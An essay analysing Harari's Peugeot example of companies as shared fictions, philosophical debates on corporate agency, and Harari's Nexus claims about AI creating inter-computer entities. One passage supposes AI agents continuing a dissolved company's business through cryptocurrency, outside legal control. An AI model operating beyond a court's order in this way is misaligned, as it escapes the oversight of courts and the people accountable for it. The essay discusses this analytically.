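# Harari's Peugeot argument: companies as shared fictions, and AI agents that could create and run them

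## Peugeot in Sapiens: how a company exists through shared belief

Yuval Noah Harari (2011) used the French carmaker Peugeot to argue that a company exists only because large numbers of people believe in it. Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made the argument in *Sapiens*, his one-volume history of the human species, which came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014.

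Harari introduces the example in chapter 2, under the heading "The Legend of Peugeot", while trying to explain how strangers cooperate. A typical chimpanzee troop has twenty to fifty members, and it holds together because they all know each other. Early humans lived similarly. About 70,000 years ago, on his account, language became rich enough for gossip, so people could learn whom to trust without having dealt with everyone themselves, and bands grew larger. Harari cites sociological research that gossip can hold together a group of only about 150 people, and he thinks this limit still applies. Personal relations and a respected sergeant can be enough to run a unit of a hundred soldiers, but not a division of thousands. Peugeot, by his figures, had about 200,000 employees, most of them strangers to one another, and in 2008 they built more than 1.5 million cars.

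His answer is that strangers cooperate when they believe the same stories. Two Catholics who have never met can pool money for a hospital, and two Serbs who have never met may risk their lives for each other. Few readers will object to calling other people's gods and nations stories, but a carmaker is a harder case. *Sapiens, pages 25-32* (2026), part of a page-by-page review of the book, suggests that Harari chose a familiar company because readers would resist the argument more if he used a religion. Peugeot's lion badge was probably another reason, since Harari has just described a prehistoric carving of a lion-headed human from the Stadel Cave in Germany, and Peugeot began in a village 300 kilometres away.

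### What the company survives

To work out in what sense Peugeot SA exists, Harari imagines removing the things it might consist of, one at a time. (SA stands for *société anonyme*, the French form of company with tradable shares.) If every Peugeot on the road were scrapped, the company would go on making new cars and publishing its annual report. If every employee were also killed and the assembly lines and offices destroyed, it could still borrow money, hire people and rebuild. It would also remain intact if all its managers were dismissed or all its shares sold. But if a judge ordered the company's dissolution, Peugeot SA would vanish, even though its factories would still stand and its workers, managers and shareholders would all be alive. Harari infers that the company has no essential connection to the physical world and calls it "a figment of our collective imagination."

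The early tests show that the company can exist without any particular set of cars, people or buildings. The example of the judge shows that having all of them is not enough for it to exist. Together they make a good case that a company is not the same thing as its parts, but the conclusion that it has "no essential connection to the physical world" needs more argument than it seems to. After the massacre, the company can recover only if someone outside it, such as a bank or a court, still treats it as a borrower and an owner.

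Physical destruction can also have legal consequences. *The Law of 24th-29th July, 1867*, the French statute that governed such companies when Peugeot became one, required directors to call a shareholder vote on whether to wind up if the company lost three-quarters of its capital. Any interested party could ask a court to dissolve the company if the directors failed to do so, or if it had had fewer than seven members for a year. Even if the factory burned down, it would take a vote or a court order to end the company, as Harari would expect.

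Lawyers, he says, call this sort of thing a legal fiction, meaning something the law treats as true for a practical purpose. Here the purpose is to let a company act as a legal person: anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or face lawsuits in its own name. Peugeot can open a bank account, must pay taxes, and can face prosecution separately from the people who own it or work for it. (Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether "fiction" is the right word for such a thing.)

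### Jean's workshop and Armand's company

Harari uses two stories to show why the fiction is useful. In one, Jean, an invented wagon-maker in thirteenth-century France, is legally the same as his business. If a wagon breaks down after a week, the buyer sues Jean personally. If Jean borrows 1,000 gold coins and the workshop fails, he has to repay the loan by selling his house, cow and land, and perhaps by selling his children into servitude. If that doesn't cover the debt, he may go to prison. Harari thinks this risk kept people from starting businesses.

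Armand Peugeot, by contrast, set up a company in 1896. The buyer of a faulty car could sue the company but not Armand. If the company had borrowed millions of francs and collapsed, he could have lost the money he had invested, but he would not have owed its creditors anything. This protection for a company's owners is called limited liability.

Harari covers the six centuries between Jean and Armand in a sentence or two, but French law changed gradually over that time. According to Rochat (2016), in *Change for Continuity*, a history of the société anonyme, a royal ordinance of 1673 already covered limited partnerships. Under the Commercial Code of 1807, sleeping partners in these partnerships risked only their contribution, while the partners who ran the business were liable for all its debts. The Code also gave the société anonyme its name and limited the liability of all its owners, though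 this practice went back to the chartered trading companies of the seventeenth century.

Merchants distrusted the société anonyme because they expected at least one individual to stake a personal reputation on a firm's debts, and in this kind of company nobody did. So the government had to authorise each new one, and officials investigated the founders' morality as well as their money, sometimes for years. Only about 750 were authorised before the 1867 statute replaced authorisation with simple registration. Harari remarks that the hard part of such a story is getting everyone else to believe it. The French record supports him, since the state had to vouch for these companies individually for sixty years.

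Rochat also distinguishes a corporation's separate legal existence from limited liability, which the Peugeot passage treats together. Harari's examples of the scrapped cars and the judge concern the company's separate existence, while those of Jean and Armand concern who pays when a business fails. A legal system can grant separate existence without limited liability, as some American states did in their general incorporation acts. In Britain and the United States, corporations were distinguished by their existence apart from their members and did not always have limited liability. In France, people cared most about the liability.

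Harari's account needs two smaller corrections. He says Armand inherited a metalworking shop, decided to go into cars and founded a company for that purpose. But Science Museum Group's *Société Anonyme des Automobiles Peugeot 1896* dates a series-built Peugeot car to 1891, five years before Armand founded the company, and the older family firm carried on with bicycles and tools afterwards. The two businesses merged in 1910.

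Harari also writes that "corporation" is the American technical term for a limited liability company. In American law, corporations and limited liability companies are separate legal forms, and founders choose between them. France makes a similar distinction. Armand's company was a *société anonyme*, while the *société à responsabilité limitée*, literally "limited liability company", was introduced only in 1925. Harari evidently means any company whose owners have limited liability, so the imprecise wording doesn't affect his argument.

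### The lawyer and the priest

Harari argues that Armand Peugeot created his company in much the same way that priests have created gods. He compares the lawyer who forms a company to a French village priest saying Mass. The priest, in the right garments, says the right Latin words over bread and wine at the right moment, and millions of Catholics behave as if God were present in them. The lawyer follows the procedure set by the French parliament, fills in an ornate document and signs it, and millions of citizens behave as if a new company existed. Neither ritual changes anything that a chemist could detect. Each works because the proper person has done the proper things and because the audience already accepts a larger story, which is Church doctrine for the Mass and the French legal code for the company.

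The legal ritual for creating a company in 1896 involved more people than Harari's account suggests. Under *The Law of 24th-29th July, 1867*, a société anonyme needed at least seven members. They had to subscribe all the capital and pay up at least a quarter of each share, and the founders had to swear before a notary that this had been done. A general meeting then checked the founders' statement and appointed the first directors and auditors. The company came into existence when those directors and auditors accepted office.

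The statute supports Harari's point even more strongly than his own account of it does. If the founders skipped one of the main steps, the company was void as far as its members were concerned, and the founders at fault became liable to outsiders. Armand could therefore have ended up personally liable, as Jean was.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the participants believe. A devout Catholic believes that the bread changes regardless of what onlookers think, while a lawyer can admit that a company exists only because courts and banks honour the paperwork, and still go on founding companies.

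This does not make the lawyer a fraud. "An imagined reality is not a lie," Harari writes, and he explains the difference with a green monkey that zoologists observed giving the alarm call for a lion when no lion was near. Another monkey fled and left its banana behind. The caller knew there was no lion and profited from the other monkey's mistake. Nobody is deceived in this way about Peugeot. Lawyers, shareholders and customers all believe the company exists, and as long as they do, it can hire people and build factories.

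### Objective, subjective and intersubjective

Four chapters after the Peugeot example, in chapter 6 of *Sapiens*, Harari gives the general theory behind it. He uses the term "imagined order" for a system of shared beliefs and rules that lets large numbers of strangers cooperate. He compares the Code of Hammurabi, which sorted Babylonians into superiors, commoners and slaves, with the American Declaration of Independence, which holds all men equal. Both present their principles as universal, though the principles contradict each other. Harari thinks neither set is right, yet each let many people live under common rules. Unlike gravity, an imagined order lasts only while people believe in it, so it depends on courts, police and schooling, and on many sincere believers, including some of the police.

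To say what sort of existence these things have, Harari distinguishes three cases. Something is objective if it exists whatever anyone believes. Radioactivity harmed Marie Curie although she did not know that it could. Something is subjective if it depends on the mind of a single person, as a child's imaginary friend does, and it fades when that person stops believing. The intersubjective lies in between. It exists in the communication network that links many people's consciousness, so that one person's death or change of mind makes little difference, but if most of them die or change their minds, it changes or disappears. Money, law, gods and nations belong here. (The definition rests on conscious minds, which becomes awkward when *Nexus*, his book of 2024, gives AI a part in making such things.)

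Directors, bank tellers, stockbrokers and car dealers all believe in Peugeot, so the company is more than the chief executive's imaginary friend. Harari says that if the chief executive alone stopped believing in it, he would soon be in a mental hospital and someone else would be in his office.

A judge is only one person, yet can dissolve the company with a single order. Harari accounts for this by arguing that each imagined order sits within a more powerful one. To dismantle Peugeot, "we need to imagine something more powerful, such as the French legal system". To dismantle the legal system, people would need to believe in something stronger still, such as the French state, and so on. They never get outside imagined orders altogether. The judge's order works because nearly everyone who believes in Peugeot already believes in the courts, and believes in Peugeot partly on the courts' authority.

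Companies are a poor fit for Harari's claim that you keep people believing in an order such as Christianity or capitalism by never admitting that it is imagined. By his own account, lawyers openly call Peugeot a legal fiction, and this has done the company no harm. Peugeot seems to need less faith to exist than a religion does, or at least faith in something other than the company itself.

### The end of Peugeot S.A.

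Something close to the judge's test took place in January 2021, when Peugeot S.A. merged into Fiat Chrysler Automobiles, a Dutch company that then took the name Stellantis. Fiat Chrysler's *Terms of the Cross-Border Merger Between FCA N.V. and PSA* (2020) provided that Peugeot S.A. would "cease to exist as a stand-alone entity". Its shares would be cancelled by law, and holders would get 1.742 Fiat Chrysler shares for each one. Everything Peugeot S.A. owned and owed would pass to the Dutch company, whose French branch would carry on the old activities "without interruption". The merger would take effect at midnight at the end of the day on which a Dutch notary executed the deed.

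Stellantis' *2021 Annual Report and Form 20-F* dates the merger to 16 January 2021. The merger ended the company Harari had named without requiring any factory to close or any worker to leave.

The merger doesn't exactly match Harari's thought experiment, because no judge ordered it and the company's obligations survived. Traders in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, needed to know who now held those obligations. CDS Determinations Committees' *Peugeot SA* (2021) records an industry panel's ruling that Stellantis was the sole successor. The brand also survived the merger, but the legal person did not, which shows why LitCharts, a study guide to *Sapiens*, is wrong to take the Peugeot of the argument to be the brand. In the revised anniversary edition of 2024, Harari still describes the company as alive and well. That is true of the brand, but false of Peugeot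 SA, the entity he set out to examine.

In chapter 6 Harari says that changing an imagined order means changing millions or billions of minds at once, but the merger that ended Peugeot S.A. took only a notary and the consent of two boards and their shareholders. A mechanic who missed the news and still believed in Peugeot S.A. the following Monday was mistaken, and a million such mechanics would have been too. The company's existence had depended on a wider belief in the French and Dutch law that gave the notary's deed its effect, not on belief in the company itself.

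## Is a company a fiction, an institution or an agent?

On the night the merger took effect, nothing physically measurable changed at any Peugeot factory. The notary's deed recorded the merger but was not part of Peugeot S.A. This is the strongest support for Harari's view. If nothing physical separates a dissolved company from an existing one, a company can't be a physical thing. Many philosophers who dislike the word "fiction" would accept that, but they disagree with Harari about what a company is instead.

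Lawyers described corporate bodies as fictions long before Harari. *Sua cuique persona?* (Gaakeer, 2016) traces the idea to the medieval Church. Pope Innocent IV (reigned 1243 to 1254) held that the law pretends a religious college is one person in matters that concern the whole body. Such a person has no flesh, soul or will, so the Church could not excommunicate a college, and no court could convict it of an offence.

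Those lawyers knew they were pretending, and they did so for particular purposes. Harari's fiction is a story that millions of people believe, which makes a company sound more like a character in a novel. In City Journal's *The Turing Machine Speaks* (2019), the English philosopher Roger Scruton asked how a company then differs from Dickens's Mr Pickwick, and why a court treats it as a person. (Scruton wrote Renault instead of Peugeot.) The question is fair because Harari's definition of the intersubjective fits Mr Pickwick rather well. He too exists in the communication between many minds, and he would survive the death of any one reader but not of all of them, though he can't owe money as a company can.

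### Searle on rights and duties

The American philosopher John Searle built a theory of institutions around that sort of difference in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). As he restated the puzzle in *Social Ontology* (2006), a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people accept it as one, yet anyone who denies that it is a twenty-dollar bill is mistaken.

Searle separates two senses of "objective". A statement is objective in the first sense if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is objective in this sense, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is not. A thing is objective in the second sense if it would exist without anyone's thoughts or feelings, as a mountain would but a pain would not. Money and companies depend on minds for their existence, but statements about them can still be true regardless of anyone's opinion.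 Harari's division into objective, subjective and intersubjective conflates the two senses. Searle wrote that he had never seen a clear explanation of "intersubjectivity", and he preferred "collective intentionality", the capacity to believe or intend something as a "we". For example, a violinist in an orchestra intends her playing as part of *our* playing the symphony.

Searle explains the next step with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings that keeps people out. Over the years the wall decays to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat it as a boundary and don't cross it. The stones now keep people out because of the status people give them. Searle's formula for this is "X counts as Y in context C". That the line of stones counts as a boundary in that community is an example of what he calls an institutional fact.

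These facts build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise may count as entering a contract. The legal steps that founded Peugeot in 1896 fit the same pattern, beginning with ink marks that counted as signatures.

The Y status nearly always adds a set of rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. They give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A debtor has a reason to pay even if he would rather not, and the debt continues while everyone concerned is asleep. This is a better answer to Scruton than any in Harari's text. In 2019 "Peugeot owes the bank money" was either true or false, and an auditor could find out which, whereas "Unicorns have one horn" is true only of the unicorns in stories.

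But what is the X that counts as Peugeot? In the 1995 book, Searle insisted that an institutional fact needs some physical realisation, even if it is only a blip on a computer disk. Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, disagreed in Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange named after the book. Smith pointed out that a blip on a bank's computer is a record of money, and nobody can spend the record. An IOU records a debt, but many debts exist without any paper. He also imagined a Dutch painting that lay in a family's cellar for ninety years before investigators established that the family owned it. He argued that the family had owned it all along, although no document recorded their ownership.

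Searle conceded the point about computer disks. He replied that the formula was only a mnemonic and that a corporation "need have no physical realization". By 2006 he was crediting Smith with discovering that some statuses rest on no object, and he called corporations a fascinating case of this. The law lets people create a company by declaring that it exists. It must have an address, officers and shareholders, but no person or object counts as the company itself. In *Making the Social World* (2010) he generalised this, arguing that people create all institutional facts by Declarations, speech acts that make something so by declaring it to be so.

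The exchange left Searle's view closer to Harari's than the words "fact" and "fiction" suggest. Both think that people make companies by saying the right words, and that companies last only while people accept them. But Searle explains mistakes better. Smith had given him the case of a murderer who hides a house owner's body, forges the land register and convinces everyone that the house is his. Smith said that the murderer counts as the owner but isn't the owner. Searle answered that people also accept criteria for what makes someone an owner, and that the murderer doesn't meet them, even if everyone thinks he owns the house. The same answer applies to the mechanics who still believed in Peugeot S.A. after the merger.

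### Hallpike's complaint

In *Sapiens*, Harari says that modern business people and lawyers are "powerful sorcerers." At least two reviewers responded with "Really?", one in The New Atlantis and the other the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike, who had lived with tribal peoples. In *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'*, Hallpike (2017) accused Harari of confusing what is immaterial with what is fictional. He wrote that the opposite of fiction is truth, not material existence. Nobody can see or touch the office of Prime Minister or a negative number, but that doesn't make either one fictional like Santa Claus.

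Hallpike also accused Harari of confusing conventions with beliefs. Tribes don't come to believe in ghosts by agreement, but people adopt conventions, such as driving on the left, deliberately and for a purpose. Hallpike considered the limited liability company a convention of this kind.

Harari could reply to the charge about fiction with his distinction between imagined realities and lies. A reader of Searle might think this reply doesn't go far enough, because the distinction concerns the speaker's honesty.

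A villager who sincerely believes in ghosts isn't lying either, but the belief is still false. To answer Hallpike, Harari would have to say that statements about Peugeot can be true, and *Sapiens* makes that hard by describing fictions as "things that do not exist at all".

Harari has a better case on conventions. In a passage excerpted by Scroll.in, he says that knowing something is a human convention and believing it has value in itself are not strictly separate in practice. People learn to respect holy books and banknotes in the same way, by watching others respect them. He says almost anyone would agree in a philosophical discussion that Microsoft is a legal fiction, but people spend very little of their time in such discussions. Hallpike's picture of conscious collective decision fits the French statute of 1867 well enough, but it fits money and language badly because both developed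 largely without anyone deciding on them.

Harari's purpose in *Sapiens* is to explain how strangers cooperate, and his explanation would change little if he called companies "conventions" instead of "fictions". The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether a company's debts are real.

### Three directors and a vote

Money and companies are both institutions, but only companies appear to make decisions. They enter markets, change their minds and sometimes break the law. Harari's and Searle's accounts contain little about whether "Peugeot decided" means more than "some people at Peugeot decided". The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that it does.

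List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a fairly modest definition of an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the two together. Somebody who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. The definition doesn't require consciousness. Not every joint effort produces a group agent. When workers strike together, List says, the agents are still the individual workers.

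Talk of a company's beliefs can't always be shorthand for the beliefs of its managers or shareholders, as a small example shows. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build if and only if demand will hold up and the loan is affordable.

| | Will demand hold up? | Is the loan affordable? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adèle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
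| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Claire | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for building and refusing to build. If the company adopted all three majority verdicts, it could not give its bank a coherent account of its plans.

The directors therefore need a procedure other than a majority vote on every question. If they vote on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow, the company builds a factory that only Adèle wants. If they vote on the conclusion and drop one of the conditions, the company officially doubts something that most of its directors believe. Either way, the company's judgement on at least one question differs from the majority's.

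A board that votes on each condition separately can even decide to build when all three directors think it shouldn't. If there is a third condition, that the planning permit will arrive in time, and each director rejects a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List cites formal results showing that a group can't in general stay rational if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that same question. The members' opinions on all the questions, taken together and combined by the procedure, may still determine the company's position.

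His positive argument for treating companies as agents is that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without describing them as agents. If our best theories can't do without something, he argues, we have provisional reason to think it is real. Physicists come to believe in electromagnetic fields in the same way. This argument is weaker than the voting example, because economists often use models they know are false but which predict well, and the model of a firm as an agent that maximises profit could be one of those.

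In *Two fallacies about corporations*, Pettit rejects the economists' view that a company is only a network of contracts between individuals. He also rejects the idea that companies can claim the rights of human beings in their own name. He doesn't think that being an agent entitles a company to much, and he argues that people should grant companies whatever rights it suits people to grant.

### Companies as artificial agents

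If companies are agents, they are artificial ones, and people have lived among them for centuries. List suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI whose hardware is social, with people and procedures doing what circuits do in a computer. The philosopher Kendy Hess called organisational structure an "AI technology" in the title of a keynote at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford conference.

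Two science fiction writers had made the comparison in December 2017, with more alarm. Charles Stross told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that companies are old and very slow AIs. He had in mind the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. Ted Chiang began an essay for BuzzFeed News with Elon Musk's version, in which an AI designed to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology executives were unwittingly describing their own companies, which pursue growth regardless of the consequences. The strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to recognise that a goal has become absurd. People who work for companies have that ability, but in Chiang's view the market gives them little reason to use it.

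This may well explain why the executives found the story so vivid, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a fear that comes from people's own habits can still be correct.

David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, wrote a book about the idea, *The Handover* (2023). He extends it to states, following Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. He sees states and companies as decision-making machines that people built out of people, and thinks the future depends heavily on how these machines use AI.

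The comparison holds up well on goals. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. The comparison also holds on persistence. Gaakeer quotes a maxim of medieval lawyers that the corporate body does not die. Peugeot S.A. eventually ceased to exist, but it outlasted Armand Peugeot by more than a century. Companies also have powers that no individual has, including the power to do damage, which List illustrates with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

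The analogy fails on speed, as Stross concedes with the word "slow". A board may take a month to decide, which gives regulators, journalists and employees time to notice and object. Software can act thousands of times in a morning. The analogy also fails on copying. Anyone with an AI system's files and enough computers can run a copy with all the abilities of the original. A lawyer can register a second company in an afternoon, but it would lack the skills of the first, which are in the heads and habits of the first company's staff.

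The deepest difference is that a company consists of people, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist. A company can't act unless some of its members act, but List notes that an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. He compares its designers to the parents of an adult child. Traditionally, a person has had to take part in every company decision, and that person can refuse, resign or call a newspaper. This reliance on people was a large part of what made companies governable. Companies have been handing some decisions to software for decades, though, so in practice the difference is one of degree.

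### Does the company act?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel after sailing with its bow doors open, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) takes this case from Pettit and calls the shortfall a responsibility gap. He thinks individuals are responsible for a company's actions only to the extent that they carried them out, authorised them or designed the organisation, and that their shares may not add up to full responsibility. He argues that the company itself can be responsible for the rest.

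An older way to describe such cases is that only people act, and some of them act in a company's name. Hobbes defined an artificial person as one who represents the words and actions of another. On this view, when the three directors adopted a voting procedure, they agreed to be bound by a result that some of them might dislike, as people do when they toss a coin. They didn't create a fourth mind. The ferry disaster, on the same view, resulted from many people's carelessness and a badly designed organisation, and the blame may seem too small for the deaths because many small faults can do enormous harm.

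Searle's theory doesn't settle whether a company is an agent. He assigns the company's powers to its president and shareholders, and says that nothing has to count as the company. But he also says that the company, not its shareholders, owes its debts. We can restate this as a duty on people, since the officers must pay the bank from the company's account. In any case, owing money is poor evidence of agency, because a dead person's estate can have debts and nobody thinks the estate does anything.

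List warns against concluding that something is responsible merely because no one else can be blamed. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it causes, even when no human is to blame. He says a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices, have the information it needs to make them, and control what it does. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, for example through ethics committees and compliance departments. A sceptic will object that the people on the committee are making the judgements. List replies that it doesn't matter how the company responds to moral reasons, as long as it does.

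The voting example supports List's claim that a company's position can differ from what any of its directors thinks, but it doesn't show that anything other than the directors and their procedure produced that position. Whether to call the result an action of the company is partly a choice between descriptions of the same events, but the choice has legal consequences. English prosecutors failed to convict the ferry company of manslaughter in 1990 because they could not first prove that a sufficiently senior individual was guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that a court could convict an organisation for gross failures in the way its senior management ran it. Innocent IV's lawyers would have thought such a conviction impossible because an organisation has no soul to condemn.

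The older description, that only people act, works only if each decision can be traced to people. The ferry company's decisions could be traced to many people, from the crew to the boardroom. If software made all of a company's decisions, someone who held this view would have to trace them to whoever set the software running, or conclude that nobody had acted.

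## Nexus: AI as a creator and manager of shared entities

Well before *Nexus*, Harari imagined a business run by software with no human owner. In *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016), he noted that the law already treats Toyota and Argentina as persons, although neither has a body or a mind. He thought the law might soon give algorithms the same status, so that an algorithm could own a transport empire or a venture capital fund and answer to no human. He told readers who found this absurd that Sumerian gods had owned much of Sumer's land five thousand years ago.

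In that version, people still create the entity by granting the algorithm its status, much as the French parliament let Armand Peugeot's company exist. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari goes further, arguing that computers can help create and sustain such entities and may one day do so without people.

### Chains with no human in them

Chapter 6 of *Nexus* compares computers with older information technology. Before computers, every chain of communication included people. A prophet's daughter could repeat his words to her husband, or a reader could interpret them in a new book. But one document could not produce another without a human in between, so people had to write the Bill of Rights even though the Constitution already existed.

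Computers can respond to one another without a human in between. Harari imagines one computer posting a fake news story. A second detects the fake and warns other computers to block it. A third takes all this activity as a sign of a political crisis and sells risky shares, and others respond by selling more. Share prices could fall within seconds, before any person had worked out why. Harari therefore calls computers members of the information network, able to make decisions and come up with ideas, whereas clay tablets, printing presses and radios only connect members.

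Harari does not think AI needs a mind to create and manage shared entities. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain and love. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, Robinson objects that AI only simulates thought. That may be true, but it matters little to this part of the argument, because an applicant turned down by a bank's software doesn't get the loan, whether or not the software was thinking.

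The largest real chain in the book is the currency market. Harari writes that foreign exchange trading averaged $7.5 trillion a day in April 2022, and that computers dealing directly with other computers did over 90 per cent of it. The $7.5 trillion matches the three-yearly survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) gave a preliminary figure of $9.6 trillion a day for that month, and its *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025) later put it at $9.5 trillion.

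The 90 per cent figure looks much too high. According to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), electronic trading made up 59 per cent of the market in April 2025, almost the same share as in 2022. Even that overstates how much trading computers do with each other, because it includes trades in which a customer asks several dealers for quotes on a screen and picks one. Computers do much of the work of pricing the euro and the dollar, but people are still involved in much more of it than Harari suggests.

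### Inter-computer entities

In chapter 8 Harari argues that these chains can produce shared entities, because something that many computers communicate about can come to exist among them, as money exists among people. His introductory example is *Pokémon Go*, a 2016 phone game that placed virtual creatures in real streets. Harari walked around the neighbourhood with his nephew but had no smartphone, so he saw only houses, trees and pigeons. His nephew saw creatures through his phone, and they met two other children who were hunting the same one. The creature existed only in the computers, yet it had brought three children to the same spot. A more serious example is a website's rank in Google's search results, which affects which businesses find customers.

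Harari's idea of an inter-computer entity resolves a difficulty in *Sapiens*, where only conscious minds could sustain a shared entity. An inter-computer entity needs only computers that keep a record of it, exchange messages about it and act on those messages.

This changes the Peugeot argument more than Harari acknowledges. Suppose a bank's software lends money to a company because the company appears in a register. The software has done the job of a clerk who believed in the company, without believing anything. Perhaps, then, the company only needed the bank to treat it as a borrower, and belief was just the usual reason banks did so. This would also explain how lawyers can call companies fictions and still found them.

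Harari places bitcoin "midway between" the intersubjective and the inter-computer. People invented it, and its price still depends on what people believe, but it can't exist outside a computer network, and trading algorithms increasingly influence its price. He expects computers to create their own currencies and cults, and he foresees "fully incorporated AIs", which he thinks American law could already accommodate.

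Harari is particularly worried about new financial devices. In the years before the crash of 2007-8, a small number of specialists invented collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of loans. Hardly anyone else, including the regulators, understood them. He thinks that if an AI invented the next such device, perhaps no human would understand it.

### The Peugeot tests again

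Harari's tests for Peugeot help to separate these cases. One example is an otherwise ordinary registered delivery company in which AI agents set prices, hire drivers and agree contracts.

| | Peugeot SA before the merger | Bitcoin | Company run by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every building and machine it used burned | It could borrow and rebuild | It would end, since no copy of the ledger would remain | It would stay on the register, idle until someone ran the agents again |
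| If a judge ordered its dissolution | It would end | The network would carry on | The legal person would end, but the agents might carry on |
| What keeps it going | People's belief in French law, on which courts and banks act | Computers that maintain the ledger, and people who want the coins | People's belief in company law, and the agents' computation |
| Who could end it | A court or its shareholders | Its users and operators, if nearly all of them gave it up | A court could end the legal person, and whoever controls the computers could stop the agents |

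Bitcoin gives the opposite results to Peugeot. Its ledger, the record of who holds which coins, sits on thousands of computers around the world. If all the copies disappeared, nobody could establish who owned what. A judge can order a defendant to hand over coins, or shut down a business that trades them, but can't dissolve bitcoin itself, because it has no register entry to strike out. If everyone stopped believing in bitcoin, the computers could go on adding to the ledger, but the coins would be worthless.

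The judge's order would end only part of the delivery company. Peugeot's managers would have understood that they no longer had a company to act for, but software that wasn't designed to check the register might go on ordering vans. In most cases it wouldn't get far, because the bank would close the account and suppliers would stop delivering. But if the agents held cryptocurrency and dealt with other agents that didn't check the register either, the business could continue with no legal existence, as an inter-computer entity in the full sense.

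Harari expects AI to gain power mainly inside institutions that people already trust. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for Noema magazine, he compares AI to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who would be weaker than any lion on the savannah but is more powerful than all the world's lions put together inside the American legal system. An AI in the same position could file the right forms, as Armand Peugeot's lawyers did, and rely on a story that people already believed, without having to persuade millions of people to believe a new one.

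### A convention among language models

There is good experimental evidence that language models can form very simple shared entities. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of AI agents played a naming game that earlier researchers had tried on people. In each interaction, two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group, and there was no reward for agreement across the group.

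Matches were rare at the start. By about the fifteenth round, groups built on three of the four models had settled on a single letter. Groups built on the least advanced model, Llama 2, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters on the list.

The groups had preferences that their individual members lacked. When the list contained only Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which was not a detectable bias over 10,000 trials. By its third interaction it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The researchers traced this to uneven reactions to similar histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next about 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful matches, which made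 agents still more likely to play it.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established letters by adding agents that always played the rival one. The share of the group needed varied with the model and the letter, from 2 per cent in one case (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent in another. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about a quarter. So a convention among agents may be very easy or very hard to end, and it would be hard to predict which from testing the agents individually.

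The winning letter fits Harari's description of an inter-computer entity. It was the group's convention only because the agents treated it as one, and no person had chosen it. But people had written the rules, set the rewards and supplied the list. The letter also carries none of the rights and duties that Searle thought essential to institutions. An agent that plays Q in a group that plays M loses points, but it hasn't broken a promise or failed to pay a debt. A currency or a company needs agents to keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them, and the naming game doesn't test that. On the other hand, the models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by 2026 standards.

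### A coin and a religion

Outside the laboratory, what agents did by themselves is much harder to determine. Truth Terminal is an AI account on X that belongs to Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey further trained an open Llama model through conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and gave it limited autonomy to post. In 2024 it posted repeatedly about "Goatseus Maximus", part of a mock religion it had built around a crude internet meme.

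Someone else then minted a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin immediately, without prompting from Ayrey. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reported that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. The reports could both be true, since Ayrey was not the only person who could prompt the bot. The bot had gained much of its audience through the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had chatted with it publicly that summer and given it $50,000 in bitcoin. GOAT's market value passed $800 million in less than two weeks, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*. People had also given the bot nearly two million coins.

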